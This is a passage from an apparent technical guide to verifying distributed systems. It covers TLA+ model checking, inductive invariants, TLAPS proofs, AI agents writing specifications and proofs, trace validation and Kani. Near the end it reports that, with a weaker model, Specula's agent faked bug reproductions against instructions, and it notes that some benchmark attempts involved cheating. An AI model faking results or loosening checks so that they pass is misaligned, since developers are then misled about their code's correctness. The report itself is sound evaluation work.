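`WF` stands for weak fairness, which means that if the action stays continuously possible, it must eventually happen. With `FairSpec` in place of `Spec`, the property holds. `Grant` has no fairness condition because a human may never approve the command.

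Weak fairness does not guarantee that an action will happen if it keeps switching between possible and impossible. On Lamport's unreliable line, the receiver can act only while a message is in the queue, and the line may lose each copy before the receiver acts. Weak fairness allows this to continue forever. Strong fairness requires an action to happen if it becomes possible again and again, so one copy must eventually get through. An engineer who uses strong fairness here assumes that the network will not lose every copy, which no finite test can confirm.

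TLC's liveness checks are slower than its safety checks and easier to misuse. Lamport gives the example of a counter that starts at 0 and keeps increasing by 2. It never equals 1, but TLC does not report a violation of the property "the counter eventually equals 1" if the engineer has capped the counter to keep the search finite. Every run then stops at the cap, which breaks the fairness condition, so TLC finds no fair run to serve as a counterexample. Lamport recommends testing the set-up with a liveness property that should fail. TLC can also give wrong answers about liveness when symmetry is switched on.

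Lamport describes liveness as probably the least important part of a specification and says engineers will usually lose little by leaving it out. The liveness bug that Amazon's engineers missed in their lock manager is a reason to be more cautious about omitting liveness. For the gate, it makes sense to check safety first, since a double payment is worse than a late one, and then to check `Served` on a small instance.

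### What a clean run proves

TLC checks the repaired gate with two workers and reports four distinct states and no error. This establishes that `runs` never exceeds one in this design, with one approval, two workers and the faults that the actions describe. It does not cover three workers. A check with too few workers can miss a fault. With a single worker, even the faulty gate satisfies the invariant in all four of its states. Covering every number of workers requires a deductive proof, which the next section discusses.

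Lamport advises engineers to "be suspicious of success". If someone left `Grant` out of `Next` and had switched off the deadlock check, TLC would visit one state and report no error. It helps to check a statement that should be false, such as `runs = 0`, which TLC should refute with a trace that ends in a payment. If it does not, the design never pays anyone, and the earlier success was no evidence that it works. The `-coverage` option also shows which parts of `Next` TLC never used.

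These precautions matter more when an AI has written the design model. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, asked AI models from 2025 and earlier to write TLA+ from plain-language descriptions. With the best prompting method, 8.6% of attempts passed TLC. Newer systems do far better, and Cheng and colleagues' system reproduced in the real code every bug it reported. But passing TLC is not evidence that a specification matches the intended system. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, point out that a specification can be so abstract that its properties become vacuous.

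TLC also has a small chance of skipping a state. To save memory, it records each visited state as a 64-bit fingerprint. If two states share a fingerprint, TLC treats the second as already visited. At the end of a run, it estimates the risk by multiplying the number of distinct states by the number of repeats it discarded, then dividing by 2⁶⁴. For the faulty gate with ten workers, the result is below one in a billion. With twenty workers it is greater than one, so a clean result from a search of that size would need support from a smaller search or a proof.

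TLC has checked only the design, and the workers' code may behave differently. Engineers can test for this by comparing the system's logs with the design model. An accurate claim about the repaired gate would be: "In a model without restarts after a crash, TLC visited every reachable state for one approval and up to ten workers, and the command never ran twice."

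## Proving an invariant for systems of every size

TLC found no errors in the repaired gate, but it checked only the numbers of workers that the engineer tried, and a fault can appear only at sizes that weren't checked. While preparing TLAPS-Bench, Cheng and colleagues found such a fault in a TLA+ specification of MongoDB's distributed transactions. A transaction could start at two routers with different read timestamps, which broke the guarantee that it sees a single snapshot of the data. Model checking had missed the fault because the configuration had only one router.

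To cover every size, the engineer needs a deductive proof, which rests on an inductive invariant like the one for the buffer function. For a TLA+ design, the invariant must meet three conditions:

1. It holds in every initial state.
2. Any permitted step from a state that satisfies it leads to another state that satisfies it.
3. It implies the property that the engineer wants.

The first two conditions imply that every state in every run satisfies the statement. The argument covers one step at a time, so it holds for runs of any length.

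### Strengthening the gate's invariant

The obvious candidate, the property "`runs` is at most 1" itself, fails the second condition, although it is true in every state the repaired gate can reach. Suppose the approval is granted, worker 1 is idle and `runs` is already 1. This state satisfies the candidate, but worker 1 can now check and run, which takes `runs` to 2.

The gate never reaches that state, because the first run would have spent the approval. However, the second condition applies to all states that satisfy the statement, reachable or not, and "`runs` is at most 1" does not mention the approval. Verifiers call such a step a counterexample to induction. The remedy is a stronger statement that excludes its starting state:

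```
IndInv == runs = IF approval = "spent" THEN 1 ELSE 0
```

This version survives every action:

- `Init` sets the approval to none and `runs` to 0, as `IndInv` requires.
- `Grant` starts with no approval, so `runs` is 0. It changes the approval to granted and leaves `runs` at 0.
- `CheckAndRun` needs a granted approval, so `runs` is again 0 beforehand. It spends the approval and raises `runs` to 1.
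- A step that changes no variable cannot make `IndInv` false.

`IndInv` allows `runs` to be only 0 or 1, so it implies that `runs` is at most 1. The argument does not depend on how many workers there are or which one acts, so it holds for any number of workers.

Strengthening the invariant cannot work for the faulty gate, because an inductive invariant must hold in every reachable state and the gate can reach a double payment. An engineer who finds a counterexample to induction must therefore work out whether its starting state is reachable. If it is, the design is wrong; otherwise, the invariant needs strengthening.

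More realistic designs need longer invariants. In the version of the gate that separates `Claim` from `Pay`, `IndInv` fails straight after `Claim`, when the approval is spent and `runs` is still 0. Four statements together replace it:

- Until the approval is spent, `runs` is 0 and no worker holds a claim.
- At most one worker holds a claim.
- While a worker holds a claim, `runs` is 0.
- `runs` is at most 1.

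The statements depend on each other. `Pay` keeps `runs` at or below 1 only because `runs` was 0 while the worker held its claim. `Pay` preserves the third statement only because no other worker holds a claim.

### Testing the invariant with Apalache

Apalache represents many states at once as formulas, which it passes to an SMT solver. By default, it performs bounded model checking. It makes a copy of the variables for each state in a run of up to ten steps, and the solver searches for values that produce a violation.

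With an inductive invariant, checking a single step is enough. Apalache's *Running the Tool* gives one command for each of the three conditions. For the gate, they are:

```
apalache-mc check --init=Init --inv=Inv --length=0 Gate.tla
apalache-mc check --init=Inv --inv=Inv --length=1 Gate.tla
apalache-mc check --init=Inv --inv=AtMostOneRun --length=0 Gate.tla
```

Here `Inv` combines `IndInv` with a statement, usually named `TypeOK`, that gives the possible values of each variable. The second command needs `TypeOK` because it supplies the workers' possible starting values. The engineer must also choose a fixed set of workers and annotate the variables with their types.

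For the second command, Apalache makes two copies of the variables. The solver then searches for values where `Inv` is true of the first copy, `Next` permits a step from the first to the second, and `Inv` is false of the second. No such values exist for `IndInv`. If the engineer had used `AtMostOneRun` instead, the solver would find the step from 1 to 2.

TLC can run the same test if the engineer uses the invariant as the initial condition. This works only if TLC can list all the states that satisfy the invariant, as Stephan Merz points out in *Discussion* (2025), a mailing-list thread.

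Apalache's result covers runs of every length but not systems of every size. The tool needs each constant to be fixed or chosen from a finite set (Konnov, 2021, *Inductive Invariants and Counterexamples in TLAPS*). In the example in Apalache's *Setting up specification parameters*, a constant can take any value from 3 to 10. A single check of the gate could similarly cover every number of workers from three to ten, but it would not cover eleven.

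### Proving it with the TLA+ Proof System

The TLA+ Proof System, or TLAPS, removes the limit on size. The engineer writes a proof in TLA+ itself, and TLAPS checks each step. The proof for the gate has one step for each condition and a last step that combines them:

```
THEOREM Spec => []AtMostOneRun
<1>1. Init => IndInv
  BY DEF Init, IndInv
<1>2. IndInv /\ [Next]_vars => IndInv'
  BY DEF IndInv, Next, Grant, CheckAndRun, vars
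<1>3. IndInv => AtMostOneRun
  BY DEF IndInv, AtMostOneRun
<1>4. QED
  BY <1>1, <1>2, <1>3, PTL DEF Spec
```

`IndInv'` is the invariant after the step. `Workers` appears only through the definition of `Next`, and the proof assumes nothing about its size.

TLAPS handles a proof one step at a time rather than searching for a proof of the whole theorem. It turns each step into a proof obligation, a self-contained formula with the facts that may be used to prove it, and sends it to other programs called backends. According to TLAPS's *Tactics*, it tries an SMT solver, then the logic prover Zenon, then the proof assistant Isabelle. `PTL` in the last step calls a separate prover for temporal logic, which handles "always" and "eventually".

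The backends use only the facts and definitions that the engineer lists after `BY`. In a large proof, expanding every definition would produce formulas too big to handle. *TLA+ Proofs* (Cousineau, Doligez and colleagues, 2012) says that forgetting a definition is a common mistake, and that the failed obligation usually shows which one is missing.

When a proof obligation is too hard for a prover, the engineer splits it. Cousineau and colleagues demonstrate this on Peterson's algorithm, which stops two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. Proving that every step preserves its invariant produced a 65-line obligation, which an SMT solver proved in a few seconds but Zenon and Isabelle could not. The engineer can first separate the steps that change nothing, then prove the variables' types separately from the main claim, and finally split the main claim into two cases, depending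 on whether the process that moves is the one the claim is about. Zenon and Isabelle can then prove every piece.

TLAPS also records which obligations it has proved, so a change to the design does not require starting the proof again. Lamport had spent several weeks, spread over several months, proving the safety of a consensus protocol when he discovered that it lacked a liveness property he wanted. He changed the protocol and proved its safety again with about 12 hours of work. TLAPS had already proved about three quarters of the obligations in the new proof.

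A failed proof doesn't show whether the claim is false or merely too hard for the backends to prove. In a 2021 mailing-list message, Merz says that TLAPS is "of no help when your invariant is not inductive" and suggests first debugging the invariant by model checking small instances. It therefore makes sense to use TLAPS only after TLC has found no reachable violations and Apalache has found no counterexample to the induction step.

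Liveness proofs need an extra argument. To prove that a granted approval leads to a run, the engineer shows that some worker can act for as long as the approval is granted, and that acting sets `runs` to 1. Weak fairness then guarantees the run. This argument requires at least one worker and an invariant that every worker is idle until the approval is spent. The safety proof requires neither, since a gate with no workers never makes a payment.

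### Why Raft has only one leader per term

The Raft replication protocol shows how much the invariant can differ from the property. Raft divides time into numbered terms. To become leader, a server starts a new term, becomes a candidate and requests votes from the other servers. It becomes leader when it has votes from a quorum, normally a majority. The required property is that each term has at most one leader.

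This property is true but not inductive. Imagine five servers, A to E, in which A already leads term 7 and B is a candidate in term 7 with votes from B, D and E. The property holds because term 7 has only one leader. But B has a majority, so its next step makes it a second leader and breaks the property.

To exclude this state, the invariant must rule out B having those votes. This requires two facts: every leader has votes from a quorum, and each server votes for at most one candidate per term. The proof also needs the fact that any two quorums share a member. If A and B both led term 7, their quorums would share a voter. That voter could have supported only one candidate in that term, so A and B would be the same server.

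The proof needs both vote uniqueness and overlapping quorums. If A had votes from A, C and D, but D could vote twice, D could also help elect B. If two votes out of four were enough to win, quorums would not have to overlap, and A and C could elect A while B and D elected B, without anyone voting twice.

The same argument is harder to prove for real code. Cheng and colleagues describe a proof that an AI agent wrote for a 601-line specification of etcd's version of Raft. In that specification, a vote can be in a message waiting to leave a server, in a message already on the network, or in a candidate's own record. The agent treated all three as ballots, each with a voter, a term and a candidate. Its invariant is that all of a voter's ballots in one term are for the same candidate.

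A server that forgot its vote in a crash could vote again after restarting. The invariant therefore ties every vote a server has sent to what that server has saved on disk. The agent then proved, with a separate lemma for each action, that no action breaks the invariant.

### How much of the proof can AI write?

TLAPS-Bench, published in November 2026, contains 265 properties from 95 specifications. Cheng and colleagues tested agents on 70 of these properties, drawn from 12 specifications, and counted a property as proved if any of three attempts succeeded. The best agent used GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort and proved 31 of the 70 (44.3%). GPT-6 Astra proved 30. Each model proved some properties that the other did not, and together they proved 35, half of the 70.

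These scores understate what agents can do on ordinary specifications, because the researchers retire most properties once agents have proved them, and the 70 that remain are hard. GPT-6.1 Sol's three attempts at all 70 cost about $329. Both leading models proved all 15 properties, including eight liveness properties, of FLASH, a protocol that keeps processors' copies of memory consistent.

The researchers also used agents to prove properties that had no TLA+ proof before:

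| Specification | Properties proved | Earlier proof |
|---|---|---|
| German cache-coherence protocol | 7 | In Isabelle |
| Bosco consensus protocol | 5 | On paper |
| Sailfish consensus protocol | 3 | In the proof assistant Rocq |
| OSWALD, SlateDB and Walgit database logs | 14 | None |
| TLC's own on-disk queue of states | 1 | None |
| Disruptor, a queue shared between threads (two versions) | 4 | None |
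| BufferedRandomAccessFile, a file-access component | 14 | None |

Some proof attempts showed that the specification was wrong. In the original SlateDB design model, an agent found a 58-step run in which a server rebuilt its data from the log and lost an entry. The researchers repaired the model, and the agent then proved all four properties. In etcd's Raft, the property was wrong because it referred to the term in which a log entry was created instead of the term in which it was committed. The researchers found 46 such problems while preparing the benchmark. Cousineau and colleagues had warned that an error in the formula is much more likely than an error in a backend to make a proof meaningless.

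Excluding cheating, the researchers counted 1,455 incomplete proofs, most of which lacked a strong enough invariant or a link from proved lemmas to the final property. In another 537 attempts, the agent handed an entire property to the backends without splitting it. Few failures were due to syntax errors.

The choice of invariant can determine whether a proof succeeds, as it did for the two leadership properties of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other distributed systems. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote roughly 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs and ran out of budget without proving either property. GPT-6 Astra proved both using an invariant that treated recorded votes and certain acknowledgements in transit as the same thing, since each indicates support for a leader.

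Astra did worse on a database protocol for serialisable transactions, which must have the same effect as running one transaction at a time. It proved that its invariant held at the start and implied the property, but it tried to prove the whole induction step with a single SMT call, which failed. It had tested the invariant with TLC only from the normal initial state. That test covers reachable states and cannot show that an invariant is inductive, as "`runs` is at most 1" illustrates.

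No agent proved that Wildfire, another cache-coherence protocol, refines the memory rules of the processor it was designed for. No agent proved that committed entries are durable in etcd's Raft either, and a database's users may care more about that durability than about leader uniqueness.

### Combining a language model with a systematic search

In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) present IC3Syn, a tool for generating the missing invariants. It prompts a language model for one piece of the invariant at a time, using an older algorithm called IC3 to determine which piece to request.

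IC3 starts from the desired property and looks for a state that satisfies it but can break it in one step. It then searches backwards for states that could lead to that one. If the search reaches an initial state, the design has a real fault. Otherwise, IC3 adds a clause that excludes the bad state. Throughout, it maintains a series of sets, each containing every state reachable within a certain number of steps. When two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is an inductive invariant.

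On the gate, IC3 would find the state with a granted approval and `runs` equal to 1. If a clause excluded only this state, IC3 would still have to exclude similar states later, such as one where `runs` is 1 before any approval. Given the specification, a language model can suggest a broader clause, such as "if the approval is not spent, `runs` is 0". Together with "`runs` is at most 1", this clause is inductive. IC3Syn uses TLC to discard suggestions that fail in reachable states and Apalache to check the rest before accepting them.

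Using the language model Claude Opus 4.6, IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in its test. When the same model had to propose whole invariants and revise them after each failure, it found invariants for 23. With that approach, the model ran out of time after 44 attempts on one version of two-phase commit, a protocol by which several computers agree to commit or abort a transaction. A failed check of a long invariant did not show which clause was wrong. IC3Syn solved the same version in 171 seconds with two calls to the model. Even with a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, IC3Syn solved 27 of the 29.

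IC3PO, an older tool without a language model, solved 26 cases and was often faster, so IC3Syn's advantages are mainly that it handles the hardest cases and works directly on TLA+. The hardest case was a MongoDB protocol for electing leaders while the set of servers changes. IC3Syn took 75 minutes and found 15 clauses, which the researchers later reduced to seven.

The search uses small, fixed instances. The researchers then used TLAPS to prove that the invariants for all 29 protocols hold at every size. AI agents wrote most of these proofs, including one of more than 3,000 lines for the MongoDB protocol.

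IC3Syn's 29 out of 29 is not comparable with the 31 out of 70 in TLAPS-Bench, because most of IC3Syn's protocols are small, standard examples, while the ZooKeeper implementation in TLAPS-Bench has a 1,840-line specification. On the MongoDB protocol, a single induction check could take more than 400 seconds, so larger specifications may be infeasible without more abstraction.

IC3Syn also leaves splitting proof obligations to other tools. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes simpler claims and TLAPS checks that they imply the original obligation. The system repeats this on each claim until the backends can prove them all. It needs an inductive invariant to start from, and IC3Syn could supply one.

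## Keeping the design model and the running code in agreement

In the repaired gate, a worker checks an approval and marks it as used in a single step. If a programmer implements that step as two database queries, one to read the approval and one to mark it, the double payment becomes possible again, even though TLC's result is still correct for the design.

Engineers have four main ways to connect a checked design to its code:

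| Method | Main cost | What a success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement proof | Several lines of proof for each line of code | Every run of the code is one the design permits, if the trusted base is right |
| Generating code from the design | A design detailed enough to run | The same, if the translator and the hand-written code around its output are right |
| Differential testing | A second, executable version of the component | The two versions agreed on every input tried |
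| Trace validation | Logging calls in the code, matched to steps of the design | The recorded runs fit the design |

### Proving that the code refines the design

A refinement proof shows that every step of the program either matches a step the design permits or leaves the design's variables unchanged. The engineer first maps each program state to a design state. For the version of the gate with separate `Claim` and `Pay` steps, `approval` might come from a database row and `runs` from the bank's records. A query that only reads the row changes neither, so it needs no matching step. In the careless program, the second worker can claim an approval that is already spent. The design permits no such step, so the proof fails.

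IronFleet, a method for building distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, uses three layers. The top layer is a short specification of the whole system. For a toy lock service, this is a list of the hosts that have held the lock, and each step adds one host. The middle layer is a protocol in which hosts pass the lock by message. The proof that the protocol refines the top layer uses the inductive invariant that either exactly one host holds the lock or exactly one message in transit carries it. The bottom layer is the code that runs on each host, which must also convert messages to bytes and avoid integer overflow.

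These proofs treat each host's step as indivisible, although steps on real machines overlap. A further argument shows that every overlapping run is equivalent to one without overlap, provided the code meets a condition that the proof tool checks.

IronFleet built a replication library and a key-value store this way. Their top-level specifications are 85 and 34 lines long, short enough for a sceptical reader to check. The systems and their shared libraries have 5,114 lines of executable code and 39,253 lines of proof. The project took about 3.7 person-years, and the verified parts of both systems worked the first time they ran. The replication library's peak throughput was within a factor of 2.4 of an unverified competitor's.

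A refinement proof still depends on the specification, compiler and operating system being correct. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three formally verified distributed systems, including IronFleet, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). MIT lecture notes titled *Study of correctness of verified systems* place these bugs at the interface between the verified and unverified parts, so a team with a refinement proof still needs to test that interface.

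### Generating the code from the design

If a tool translates the design into code, programmers have less opportunity to depart from it. *Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, 2015) presents a framework in which engineers write a system and prove it correct in the proof assistant Coq, now named Rocq. A tool then extracts an OCaml program. According to slides from the University of Washington, the resulting data store ran about 10% slower than etcd. The trusted base, meaning the parts assumed to be correct, includes Coq, OCaml, the operating system and a thin layer of hand-written code.

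Engineers who generate code from a design still have to prove the design correct. Verdi's proof that Raft servers apply the same commands in the same order was about 30,000 lines long, and some of the invariants it relied on were still unproved when the slides describing it appeared.

A design model written for TLC also usually lacks details that a running program needs. PGo extends PlusCal to let engineers add those details and generate a program in Go. But PGo still needs hand-written connecting code, and *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this may discourage companies from adopting it.

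An AI model can also write code from a finished design. Bisharat and colleagues mention that Gregory Terzian has used TLA+ specifications to guide language models in writing Rust. Unlike Verdi's translator, a language model follows no fixed rules that an engineer could inspect or prove correct, so its code needs the same checks as a programmer's.

### Testing the code against a proved reference

Cedar is a language from Amazon for writing authorization policies, which determine who may do what in an application. Its engine allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes how the team wrote the engine twice, first as a short reference version in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and also as a fast production version in Rust.

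The Lean reference has 1,673 lines and the Rust code has 15,693. The team wrote another 5,714 lines to prove properties of the reference, for example that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy and that the order of policies makes no difference.

The team could have deployed C code generated from the Lean version, but debugging it would have required knowing both C and Lean. C also isn't memory-safe, so a bug in Lean's compiler could have introduced a security vulnerability.

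The team uses differential random testing to check that the two versions agree. A program generates millions of policies and requests, gives each to both versions and compares the outputs. The tests run every day, for six hours on each part of the system.

The team's main test generator first creates a schema, which lists the types of users and resources, and then creates data, policies and requests to fit it. If it chose the data, policies and requests independently, most policies would refer to things that did not exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling. Even with the schema, about a third of the policy conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false", so the team added another generator that produces richer expressions.

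Proof work exposed four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks policies for type errors before they run. Random testing exposed another 21 across Cedar, ten by comparing the two versions and eleven by testing properties of the Rust code directly.

A disagreement does not show which version is wrong. In one case the Lean reference wrongly rejected a valid internet address. In another, the versions measured the length of a string differently, and the team removed the feature because it would have confused users.

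Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. In one, the Rust engine implemented the `in` operator incorrectly, but the generators never produced an input that revealed it. In another, the validator ran forever on certain rare inputs, which the team discovered while trying to prove in Lean that it always finishes. The next section describes a further Cedar bug, found with Kani.

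This method suits Cedar because the same policies, data and request should always produce the same decision. But the gate's workers can act in several valid orders, so there may be no single correct output to compare against.

### Trace validation, step by step

Trace validation compares the order of events in a real run with the orders that the design permits.

The programmer instruments the code by adding a logging call wherever the program completes a step of the design. Cirstea and colleagues recommend logging when the program updates shared state, for example when it sends a message, takes a lock or writes to disk. In the gate, a worker should log `Claim` when it marks the approval as used and `Pay` when the bank accepts the payment.

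**Record a run.** Each worker writes its own log, and a script merges them using timestamps or a logical clock, which is a counter that tracks the order of events across machines. The careless program might produce:

```
{"event": "Grant"}
{"event": "Claim", "worker": "w1"}
{"event": "Claim", "worker": "w2"}
{"event": "Pay",   "worker": "w1"}
{"event": "Pay",   "worker": "w2"}
```

**Ask whether the design permits it.** The engineer writes a second specification that reuses the design's actions but allows each one only when it matches the current line of the log:

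```
TraceClaim(w) == /\ line <= Len(Log)
                 /\ Log[line].event = "Claim"
                 /\ Log[line].worker = w
                 /\ Claim(w)
                 /\ line' = line + 1
```

Here `Log` is the recorded run and `line` is a new variable that starts at 1. TLC searches for a path through the design that uses every line of the log. If the log omits a variable, TLC tries every value the design allows for it. The log passes if at least one finite behaviour that the design permits is consistent with the log.

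In this example, TLC matches the first two lines. At line 3 the approval has already been used, so worker 2 cannot claim it and no path continues. TLC has no single counterexample to show, because the failure is that no path matches every line. To locate the divergence, TLC can report the longest match, and the engineer can use a debugger to inspect the state where that match ends.

The engineer must then decide whether the code or the design is wrong. In Cirstea and colleagues' example of two-phase commit, a coordinator counted "prepared" messages without recording who had sent them. When a participant repeated its message after a timeout, the coordinator could count it twice and commit too early. In another program, the design was too strict because it did not let a machine send a message to itself.

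Sometimes the design and the code are both right but divide the work differently. A Raft server may update its term and append new entries in one step, while the design uses two. The engineer can log two events or tell TLC to treat the two actions as one. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes another adjustment, in which the trace specification replaced the design's set of messages with a collection that counts copies, because sending the same message again did not change the set.

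That framework, CCF, is also Cirstea and colleagues' most significant case. Engineers wrote a TLA+ specification of CCF's existing consensus code and corrected it by checking it against logs from the test suite. Model checking the corrected specification then revealed serious safety violations, which new tests confirmed in the code. This trace validation now runs automatically as part of CCF's regular testing.

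The method does not always work so well. Davis's *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* describes experiments with two MongoDB products in 2020. The engineers gave up on checking traces from the main database server because the code was huge, its internal concurrency was complex and the specifications were too simplified. Cirstea and colleagues think some of these difficulties arose because the engineers did not use TLC to infer missing values or combine steps.

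The amount of detail in the log affects how much computation checking takes and how reliable the result is. For a 90-line log of two-phase commit with 16 participants, TLC explored 91 states when the log recorded every variable and action. When the log recorded only the names of actions, breadth-first search did not finish within an hour, and depth-first search explored about 557,000 states. If the log omits details, TLC may also accept a faulty run by filling them in with values that never occurred.

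### Why passing traces do not prove the code correct

Trace validation covers only the runs that someone recorded. If worker 1 always finishes marking the approval before worker 2 reads it, even a program with a race condition produces a log with one claim and one payment. Thousands of such logs would pass validation without exposing the race. Engineers can make it more likely that a recorded run triggers the race by varying message delays and injecting failures, but they cannot record every possible run.

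The method also checks only what the code logs, so TLC cannot reject a payment made through a route without logging. A finite log does not test liveness either.

Passing traces do not show that the design model is strict enough. If the model allowed any worker to claim any approval at any time, every log of claims would pass. This becomes a serious problem when an AI writes the design model and is tasked with making the traces pass.

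### Can AI write a design model that fits the code?

Trace validation is easiest when programmers worked from a design in the first place. For existing code without one, writing a faithful design model can take experts months. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, introduced a benchmark that tests whether AI can do this for eleven systems, ranging from 175 to 5,360 lines of code. It gives four scores:

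- **Syntax:** whether the design model is valid TLA+, with partial credit for valid actions.
- **Runtime:** the share of its actions that TLC can execute without an error.
- **Conformance:** the share of logged code actions that pass trace validation.
- **Invariants:** the share of supplied safety and liveness properties that hold in the states TLC explores.

In May 2026, the benchmark's developers reported in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* that leading AI models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. They often described a textbook protocol instead of the actual code. In ZooKeeper's leader election, for example, a server replaces a peer's old vote when a new one arrives. Claude Sonnet wrote a design model that kept both votes, so it could count votes that the real server had discarded.

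By then the developers had also changed how they scored conformance. They now split each log into single steps, each with the state before and after it, and test every step separately. This shows which actions are wrong, but an action that never appears in a log gets no score. For example, one lock operation could not be tested because no run had used it.

SysMoBench tells the AI which actions to include and supplies the invariants, so a high score does not show that an AI can do two of the hardest parts of the job, deciding what to model and discovering what should be true. The invariant score can also penalise an accurate design model, because a faithful description of buggy code should violate an invariant. The choice of systems is narrow too. A blog review, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), points out that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election.

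### How Specula finds bugs

Specula, the AI system described in July 2026 by Cheng and colleagues, attempts the whole job. It uses coding agents in five stages:

1. The agents infer invariants from code, comments, tests, bug reports and revision history, and must cite evidence for each one. About 79% of the invariants concern the particular code, and the rest come from the underlying protocol.
2. They write a TLA+ design model of the system, then derive smaller versions for particular scenarios, such as a server losing its vote during a change of membership.
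3. They add logging to the code, record runs and validate the traces. If a trace fails, they repair the design model or the logging.
4. TLC searches the scenarios for violations of the invariants.
5. The agents try to reproduce each violation in the real code, for example by adding delays to force the same order of events. They may not create an illegal state directly or change the program's logic.

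Repairs in the third stage could make the design model too permissive. While repairing a model of Kudu's version of Raft, an agent let a follower overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The recorded traces then passed, but TLC found that a delayed message could now erase a committed entry, which violated the invariant that servers agree on committed entries. The correct repair erased entries only when they conflicted with the message.

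Trace validation rejects a design model that forbids something the code has done, and model checking rejects one that permits a forbidden state. Using both makes overfitting harder, but some errors can still pass, such as a model that permits steps the code can never take but that break none of the chosen invariants.

An agent could also mistake a real bug for a modelling error and tighten the design model until it no longer allows the buggy behaviour. Cheng and colleagues expect trace validation to reject such a change, but it would do so only if a recorded run contained that behaviour, which is unlikely for a rare race condition.

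### A lost cancellation in GCC

GCC's libgomp library helps programs divide work among threads. Its developers asked for help checking an unmerged patch that sped up its barrier, a point where threads wait until all of them have arrived.

The barrier stores a round number and several status flags in one integer. One flag records that a thread has asked to cancel the work. When the barrier moved to the next round, the new code rebuilt the integer from the round number alone, which cleared every flag. It then restored one other flag but not the cancellation flag.

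The error matters only if a cancellation is in progress when the barrier advances:

1. A thread requests cancellation, which sets the flag.
2. Some threads see the flag and stop.
3. The leading thread advances the barrier and clears the flag.
4. The remaining threads see a normal round and continue working.

The invariant was that a cancellation flag, once set, must stay set through the move to the next round. An ordinary test is unlikely to hit the brief moment when the flag can be lost. The fix copies the flag into the new integer.

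Checking the patch took about six hours of computing and 1.5 hours of human review. It also exposed a deadlock that had been in an existing barrier for about five years. The patch's developer confirmed both bugs and fixed the cancellation bug.

### What Specula's results establish

Cheng and colleagues used Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new and 42 were known but unfixed. The researchers had reported 89 bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. The median cost per system was $57, and the median time was 3.69 hours. Many of the results came from earlier versions of the tool.

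The researchers also compared Specula with two simpler approaches on five systems, using Claude Opus 4.8 each time:

| Approach | Conformance score | Bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coding agent | 70% | 2 | 5 |
| Coding agent with TLA+ tools | 75% | 3 | 2 |
| Specula | 100% | 62 | 0 |

Specula cost between 4.8 and 37 times as much as the plain agent, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work. But access to TLA+ tools alone made little difference, which suggests that the cycle of checking and repair mattered. Agents had to repair the design model for all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36. Only 47.5% of the violations that reached the reproduction stage proved to be real bugs, so without that stage developers would have received about as many false reports as real ones.

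The results also depend on the AI model. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found ten of the 62 bugs. In six cases the agent faked a reproduction by putting an illegal state into the running program, despite instructions not to. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Specula found no bugs.

Even with the strongest model, Specula does not prove that the code has no bugs. The agents may omit relevant code or fail to infer an important invariant, and TLC may run out of time before reaching a fault. Less than 1% of the invariants concerned liveness, although Specula also looks for deadlocks.

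## Checking Rust code with Kani

The design model of the approval gate leaves out payment amounts, so neither TLC nor trace validation can catch a mistake in a worker's arithmetic. Kani checks the code itself. An engineer chooses a function and the inputs to consider, and Kani tries to show that none of those inputs makes the function fail.

### What the Rust compiler leaves open

Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and which parts have borrowed it. While one part can change a value, no other part may use it. Ordinary Rust code that compiles therefore cannot follow a null pointer, use memory after freeing it, or let two threads write to the same memory without coordination. These checks do not prevent the gate's double payment, which can happen even when the workers take turns properly.

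According to Delmas and colleagues, the Rust compiler cannot prove that unsafe operations are correct, that the program never panics, or that it computes the right answer.

Rust allows unsafe operations, such as reading through a raw pointer, only in code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer takes over responsibility for safety from the compiler. Delmas and colleagues cite studies that found unsafe blocks in about a quarter of published Rust packages. More than half of the unsafe functions in the standard library depend on conditions stated only in comments.

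The Kani tutorial gives an example of an error in unsafe Rust code that tests miss. A function can read one position past the end of an array. Ordinary Rust checks the position at run time and stops the program if it is out of bounds, so a random test finds the fault immediately. If the function skips that check inside an unsafe block, the same test passes because none of the bad reads happens to cause a crash. Kani still finds the fault, for instance a read of position 2,464 in an array whose last position is 2,463.

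A panic is Rust's controlled stop when something goes wrong, such as an assertion failing. It is safer than corrupting memory, but an outsider who can trigger one can take a service down.

### A spending limit

Suppose each worker also enforces a spending limit, with all amounts in cents. The function below decides whether a payment fits, and the proof harness tells Kani how to call it:

```rust
fn within_limit(spent: u32, cost: u32, limit: u32) -> bool {
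    spent + cost <= limit
}

#[cfg(kani)]
#[kani::proof]
fn check_within_limit() {
    let spent: u32 = kani::any();
    let cost: u32 = kani::any();
    let limit: u32 = kani::any();
    within_limit(spent, cost, limit);
}
```

A harness looks like a unit test, except that `kani::any()` stands for every value of the type. The three numbers have 32 bits each, so this harness covers 2⁹⁶ combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The `cfg(kani)` line keeps the harness out of normal builds. After installing Kani, the engineer runs `cargo kani`, which checks every harness in the package.

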